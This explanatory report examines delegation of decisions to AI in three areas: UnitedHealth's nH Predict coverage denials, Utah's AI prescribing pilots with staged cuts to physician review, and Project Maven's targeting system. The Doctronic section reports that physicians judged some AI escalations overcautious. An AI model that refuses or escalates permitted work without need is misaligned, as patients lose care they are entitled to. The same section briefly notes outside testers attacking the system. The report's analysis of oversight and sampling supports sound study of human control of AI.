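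The new defence rests on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally will not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the patients claim, among other things, that they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised human review. They argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known about this theory since 2023 and raised the defence far too late. Three days after the ruling, the company again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

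### Why a 90% reversal rate proves less than it seems

The patients allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the program was inaccurate. UnitedHealth Group rejects the claim and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure were correct for UnitedHealth, it would cover only appealed denials, and The Hospitalist reports that 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

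Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and 180 of those appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on them:

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,178 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20,140 | 20.1% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 90.0% |

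People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for those who don't. But some of the sickest patients have the strongest cases and are least able to appeal. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a hospice and palliative care hospital in New York, told STAT that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". An insurer can also concede an appeal to avoid the cost of fighting it, and the patients accuse UnitedHealth of paying late-stage appeals so that none would reach a court.

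A successful appeal does not necessarily settle the matter either. Gloria Bent won appeals against two denials of nursing care for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but a third denial followed within days and she lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and returned the next day to hospital, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis.

A random sample of unappealed denials would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent physicians reviewed 400 of them without knowing the forecast, they could estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. To learn whether the program contributed to the errors, they would also need to compare denials issued around the forecast date with other denials.

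### Medicare's rules and the WISeR programme

Medicare regulations already require insurers to decide each patient's case individually. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota noted that an insurer has to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened the rules in April 2023, effective in 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must now follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and can add their own only where those are incomplete.

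In February 2024 CMS told insurers how its coverage rules apply to algorithms. Insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but they cannot end payment based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. This guidance addresses the central allegation against UnitedHealth almost exactly. It is hard to enforce, though, because a denial letter can cite the proper criteria whether the physician reached the conclusion independently or started from the forecast.

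In January 2026 CMS brought technology companies into traditional Medicare too, through a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. In six states, these companies use AI and other tools to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The services do not include nursing-home stays. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

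WISeR's requirement for human review closely resembles the one UnitedHealth says it already follows. In both, a machine can support approval, but only a qualified person can deny coverage. This rules out fully automatic denials, but it does not guarantee that the clinician has enough time to read the file or can disagree with the software without being penalised.

### Override rates, penalties and outcomes

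An override rate measures how often people depart from a program's output. For nH Predict, one version is the share of patients whose coverage continues past the forecast date. Recoveries vary widely, so if the forecast is only advice, coverage should end on dates scattered around it. If coverage often ended on the forecast day or the day after, as Frances Walter's did, that would suggest the forecast had become a deadline. Comparing averages would not reveal this pattern, because the average stay can match the average forecast even when no patient leaves on the predicted day.

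A low override rate could also mean that the forecasts are good. It is more worrying if the rate falls after managers tighten a target while the patients and the program stay the same. naviHealth's change of target from 3% to 1% allows this comparison, provided that the analysis treats short stays the same way in both years. Counting how often coordinators ask for an extension and how often physicians agree would also help. Lynch and two other former case managers said that most of their requests failed, so if requests become rare, staff may have given up on asking.

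Penalties are easier to check because they appear in performance goals, retraining orders and dismissals. A target that penalises long stays but not premature discharges pushes every doubtful case toward early discharge. The evaluation and disciplinary records in the Lokken case start before naviHealth worked for UnitedHealthcare, so they could show whether penalties for departing from the forecast began or grew after the purchase of naviHealth.

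An insurer could check whether the overrides were justified by tracking deaths, returns to hospital and falls at home among patients whose coordinator asked for more time. Some medical directors probably approve these requests more readily than others. If cases reach them more or less at random, comparing the patients of lenient and strict directors would come close to an experiment. If the strict directors' patients returned to hospital more often, the coordinators were right to ask for more time. Simply comparing patients who got more time with those who did not would mislead, since directors presumably grant extensions to the sickest patients.

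## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and planned reductions in physician review

Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicines under contracts that set out in advance how physician review will be reduced. At naviHealth, by contrast, former employees described a forecast that became more influential through staff targets, without formal approval. Doctronic's system, the first in Utah, went live in January 2026 and renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. On 5 October, Nolla Health's AI began writing new prescriptions for acne. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two more pilots, from Legion and August AI.

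Nolla's system makes broader decisions than Doctronic's, because a new prescription requires deciding what the patient has and which drug to use, while for a renewal a clinician has already decided both. The stakes are probably lower, though, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, while Doctronic's list includes blood thinners.

### What the contracts permit

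Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive such rules to test a technology, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office's contract with Doctronic is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

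The agreement covers 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and a medicine for irregular heartbeat. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the system checks a prescription database for anything newer. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. Complex cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

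The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for these renewals, but injured patients can still sue. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state later had the company clarify those terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy went further with Nolla. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids any terms that limit Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The agreement runs for 12 months from launch and covers only services in the company's proposal.

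Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. Either the Office or the company can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, for any reason.

### How review falls

| Pilot | Physician approves before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
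| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's stages. Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. The signed agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes it as 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much larger test.

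In the first stage, a physician reviews the case before the patient gets the medicine. In the second, the patient may already have the medicine when a physician reads the case, but a phone call can still stop the treatment early, for example on the third day of a 90-day supply. In the last stage, physicians don't review most prescriptions unless someone asks.

Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure at each stage but sets no passing thresholds. In Legion's pilot, the AI must have physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first threshold, which allows at most four disagreements. It would almost certainly fail the second, which allows at most nine, but by then its prescriptions would have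 gone to patients.

The state told its medical board in April that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next stage, but did not give a numerical threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

### Doctronic's first results

In May the state published results for the first five months. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals and passed the other 28 to a physician. The first physician to review the recommendations agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other six or seven. A second physician accepted most of those, leaving about two that neither physician would have renewed on the information available.

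The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The higher figure is less informative because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% mark on either figure. That mark may be unrealistic for renewals, since *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. A company also gets a higher agreement score if its reviewers seldom object, and Doctronic's reviewers were its own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

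Reviewers also worked from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the record might look complete and the physician might approve it. Comparing the AI's decision with the physician's would then not reveal the error.

Physicians considered about 19 of the 28 escalations justified and nine overcautious. The state welcomed the caution and said it was not "rushing" to reduce it, according to a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analysis rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that safeguards made harm to typical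 users unlikely.

### Rare errors in small samples

A few hundred patients without a serious error are weak evidence about rare harms. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

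| Patients without a serious error | Stage completed | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, approval in advance | 3.0% |
| 250 | Doctronic, approval in advance | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, review afterwards | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, review afterwards | 0.24% |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower, particularly for acne creams. But a system that makes a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions would make about 100 among 100,000 patients, and it would have a 61% chance of making none among Nolla's first 500.

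The figures also combine all cases. Doctronic's first 250 patients average 1.3 per drug on its list, and many of the rarer drugs may not come up at all because most people take the same few common medicines. A clean record on statins is little evidence that the AI handles a heart-rhythm drug well.

Once every case no longer gets a review, detection depends on the sample. Suppose that Nolla's weekly sample contains 20 cases and that the physician recognises every error in it:

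| True error rate | Chance that one week's sample contains an error | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | About 29 years |

At 1,000 prescriptions a week, a 1% error rate would produce about 150 errors in those 15 weeks. A sample of fixed size also covers a smaller share of cases as the service grows. Doctronic's 5% sample would grow with the service, reaching 500 checks a month at 10,000 monthly renewals. However, 500 checks would have only a 39% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

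Random samples can reveal that a system has become much worse, but they are poor at finding rare harms. Focusing more of the checks on blood thinners, or on patients who take many medicines, would find more dangerous errors for the same effort. Doctronic's agreement requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the AI escalates cases it has flagged as difficult, and the more dangerous mistakes are likely to be among those it wrongly classified as easy.

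Reports of harm could fill part of the gap, but only if someone connects the harm to the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a patient's regular doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription, although the renewal is entered in a database that the doctor may be able to check through their records system. A doctor who later treats a side effect may not know that an AI renewed the drug.

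### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own process for approving later changes to medical AI. Congress explicitly authorized it in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer lists specific future modifications, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

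A maker of colonoscopy software could, for instance, plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals and release the new version only if it found at least as many adenomas on a fixed test, with no more false alarms. A change missing from the plan is not approved in advance, and the manufacturer must work out whether it needs a new application. Such plans also generally don't cover changes to the intended purpose, the use for which a system was designed, tested or approved. If the software began advising doctors which growths to leave in place, that new use would need its own review. European law also allows for changes planned in advance.

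Such a plan governs the product but does little to control how closely people check it. A clinic can stop reading an AI's recommendations without any change to the software. The Utah pilots have also gone without federal review so far. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

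Utah's agreements schedule the reduction in physician review but are vague about changes to the software, which is nearly the reverse of an FDA plan. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and training that draws on clinical outcomes, but it sets no test that each new version must pass. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were overcautious.

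Tuning the AI to escalate fewer requests could help patients. If it eliminated only the nine overcautious escalations, approvals would rise from 72 to 81 per 100 requests. But a more permissive system would probably also approve some of the 19 requests that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. The 91% agreement rate applies to the system before tuning, so the new version would need its own period of full review.

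Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned in JAMA Health Forum about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Utah now lists her among its healthcare AI advisers. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The Office would have to approve a longer list, but the agreement does not require the new drugs to start at the first stage.

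### Access, cost and the physicians' objections

All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. A patient in these areas who runs out of refills may wait weeks for an appointment just to continue a medicine they have taken for years. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. Doctronic argues in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that requiring a physician to review every case would make the shortage permanent.

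Nolla's pilot starts at $4.99 a month. The company's earlier service, in which clinicians reviewed treatment plans, was $59 a month, according to Athletech News. That price included medication, so the difference reflects more than the cost of a clinician. Nolla cites an average wait of 36 days to see a dermatologist.

Doctronic's strongest claim is that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford it. Even if the same share applies to deaths, that is about 37,500 a year, and quicker renewals could prevent only some of them. About three months into the pilot, the Office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

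Physicians object that a renewal is a medical decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board had learned of the pilot only after launch, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The JAMA Health Forum commentary adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, so patients whose prescriptions renew automatically could miss preventive care.

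Ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects may well be more thorough than a busy practice. The AI should be compared with the care patients currently get, including those who get no renewal in time. On the evidence so far, Doctronic's system looks reasonable for common, stable treatments, but a physician has authorized every renewal, so the pilot has not yet tested how safe the system is without that authorization.

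The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good response to concerns about the first stage, but it doesn't address the later stages, which were the board's main concern. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

### Whether the stages can run backwards

Utah has tightened Doctronic's pilot in some respects by removing one drug from the list, adding outside validation of the company's data and strengthening the health record requirements. The last change followed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined in May whether the AI should have access to the patient's existing records. The conditions for Legion and Nolla also suggest that officials learned from the first contract.

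Doctronic's agreement has no rule that moves the pilot back a stage and restores advance approval after a serious error, a major software update or a drop in how often physicians agree with the system. The Office can demand a plan to fix a breach, and it told the medical board that it has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". It could therefore insist on a return to full review, because the company would risk losing its waiver if it refused. But an official would first have to notice the problem in a monthly report and then decide to act. Under Nolla's agreement, all parties must sign any change to the company's proposal, so the Office would need Nolla's consent to rewrite the stages.

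A rule that automatically restores closer review would be easy to write. One confirmed serious error could put the affected drug back under advance approval. A new model version or an addition to the drug list could start again at the first stage. Companies would probably resist a rule that a single disputed case could trigger, so an independent party would have to confirm the error.

Returning to full review would also require enough physicians to do it. If a review takes three minutes, checking 5% of 10,000 monthly renewals takes 25 hours, and checking all of them takes 500 hours. A company that charges $4 a renewal has little reason to keep that many physicians available, and patients who rely on the service would face delays while the company found more. The Office could require each company to show that it has enough physicians for full review before reducing the share they check, and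 could repeat this assessment as the number of patients grows. This will matter more if the programme expands. The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

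## Project Maven, from labelling drone video to proposing targets

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 by using AI to label objects in drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now proposes targets, ranks the forces that could strike them and passes on the order to attack. Unlike Utah's prescribing pilots, Maven grew without a plan published in advance. The Pentagon added one function after another over nine years. It maintains that people still make every decision to fire.

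### Nine years of added functions

| Date | New function or use | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Labels vehicles and people in drone video | Whether each label was right, and what to do about it |
| 2020–2022 | Combines many sensors on one map and nominates possible targets | Which nominations to accept, and which to strike first |
| Late 2024 | A language model answers questions and drafts ranked target lists | What to ask for, and which targets to approve |
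| By March 2026 | Ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out a strike | Which one to send, and whether to give the order |
| February–April 2026 | Supports a campaign against 13,000 targets in Iran | Officially, every decision to fire |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon orders a lasting place for Maven in its budget | Congress still votes on the money |

There was a good reason for Maven's original task, labelling drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than analysts could watch, so some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Google helped build the first version but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter against the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

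Even a labelling tool can influence who gets attacked, because people act on what it brings to their attention. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. While most surveillance was focused on his compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander decided to attack, but might not have considered it without Maven's detection.

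The army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says the test "did not go especially well", but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. Maven put information from previously separate systems on one map. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

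Analysts could use the time saved to check the software's output, which would strengthen human oversight, but commanders can also use it to process more targets. Checking matters because the software makes mistakes. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The algorithms have probably improved since then.

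The language model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir connected to Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can request lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. An analyst checking a label only has to decide whether the object is a truck, while an officer with a ranked list starts with the targets the system ranks highest and may never reach those further down.

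Maven also suggests how to attack. In one program, a user selects a target, compares the available forces by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but each gave someone a chance to notice a mistake.

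### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions an hour

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war in 2003. The corps did this in exercises that ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The study covers how the army developed the system and deliberately omits operational details, so outsiders cannot check how the two cells were compared.

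The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour comes from the same study. Probasco describes it as something army leaders hoped to achieve, though it is sometimes quoted as an existing capacity. It includes decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also calls it the "ultimate goal".

Only the Iran figure comes from a war fought with Maven. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

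If the work is shared equally, the time available for each decision is the number of people multiplied by the working time and divided by the number of decisions:

$$\frac{20 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}{1{,}000} = 72\ \text{seconds}$$

| Pace | People on duty | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, the army's goal | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour, with the staff of 2003 | 2,000 | 2 hours |
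| 1,000 a day, as on the first day in Iran | 20, around the clock | 29 minutes |
| 342 a day, the average over 38 days | 20, around the clock | 84 minutes |

If the army met its goal and two people had to examine every target, each person would have only 36 seconds per target. The second row shows that cutting staff matters as much as the pace.

None of these results measures how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. They combine the staffing level from an exercise with either a hoped-for pace or the pace of a real campaign, which almost certainly involved far more than 20 people. Planners had probably also chosen many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. But an average can also overstate the time spent on some targets, since a team might study one bunker for days and approve a routine-looking building almost at once.

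### Human approval at high speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote during the second week of the war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. The military describes Maven as a decision-support system, which informs and recommends while a person formally decides. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour.

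Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval means much at this pace. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that the approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point.

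Both sides can be right, as in the dispute over who really decided UnitedHealth's denials. Cooper described who gives the order, while the critics ask what that person knew and whether they could realistically have refused. The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would help answer the critics' questions, especially if it fell as the pace rose. The Pentagon does not appear to have published that share or how long reviewers took.

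A faster campaign can also cause more harm without becoming less accurate. If, hypothetically, one target in 500 is a mistake, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake every five days, while a force that strikes 1,000 makes two a day. The total over a war depends on whether the faster force stops sooner or hits more targets. In Iran, Cooper reportedly told the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting was still going on in late November.

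Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody questions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can produce such errors faster. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. But the number of strikes that relied on Maven in its early years remains classified, and other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. In a rare case, a Central Command official publicly linked Maven to specific strikes in early 2024, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, according to Airwars.

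### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports range from 150 to 175 dead. President Trump blamed Iran without providing evidence. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault.

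The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The US targeting data apparently did not reflect the change. According to The Decoder, at least one analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note was not in the official targeting database.

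Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By July, Just Security was citing reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

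There is therefore good evidence that a US strike hit the school and that outdated information was a major cause. No public evidence shows that Maven selected the school or that an AI error led to the strike. If the final report confirms overreliance on AI, that will probably mean people skipped a check because they trusted the system. That would be consistent with the denials in March, since an old database entry can mislead people with or without AI. No AI was involved when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

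More time to review the target might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Finding the error required comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person, which would strengthen human control through more automation.

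The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a standard intelligence review of it.

### What the autonomous-weapons directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguous wording about human judgement.

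The directive does not require a human in the loop, although some officers believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said it does and calls him "simply wrong". The directive requires senior officials to review certain highly autonomous weapons that can kill. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review for urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

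These requirements largely do not apply to Maven because it only recommends targets, and people approve every strike. The principle of human judgement still guides how the military uses it, but software that only gives advice does not need the senior review, the strictest part of the policy, however much its advice influences decisions.

Members of Congress have tried to close this gap. A House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version stresses human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Neither version appears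 to have become law by early December.

A separate bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This is a sensible defence against software errors, but it would not have helped in Minab if the second source had been the same outdated database. The law would therefore also need to limit how old the information can be. Legislation would at least be harder to undo than a directive, which the executive branch can revise or waive without Congress, as an expert told Small Wars Journal (2026).

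### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept the wording within three days, and the company refused on the 26th. The war began on the 28th, with Claude still built into Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

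The Pentagon reasonably argues that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so "any lawful use" could include weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Anthropic's contract therefore restricted Claude's decision scope where public rules did not. But its ban on autonomous warfare would not have stopped Claude from ranking targets in Maven if a person approved the strikes.

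Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Claude therefore remains barred from the Pentagon's supply chain. After the ruling Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

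### How hard Maven would be to withdraw

When Google left in 2018, Maven was a young project with few users, and the Pentagon could replace its main partner quickly. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Each new user makes it more expensive to retrain the force on another system and harder to withdraw Maven.

The Pentagon's spending on Maven adds to this commitment. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to bring the system to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, meaning a formally approved purchase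 with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Congress can still refuse the money, but it would then be cutting an established programme rather than declining to fund an experiment. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 fiscal year.

Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A commander who lost confidence in its target lists might therefore have trouble switching them off without losing many other functions. The old way of working needed about 100 times as many people, and soldiers trained only on Maven may not know how to do it. The Pentagon could measure this dependence by having a targeting cell work without Maven for a week and recording how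 many targets it can still examine properly.

The dispute with Anthropic partly tested how much the Pentagon depends on a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September. Eight days later, he said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A language model inside Maven can therefore be replaced within months, at least under heavy political pressure. Replacing Palantir's platform would probably take much longer, because it contains the data connections and the approval process, and users are accustomed to it.

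A quick replacement also raises questions about testing. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Neither popularity nor speed shows how often a model puts the wrong building on a target list. The Pentagon could compare the old and new models on past cases, such as Minab, in which investigators have since established what was at the site.

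## AI developers' safety commitments and emergency pauses

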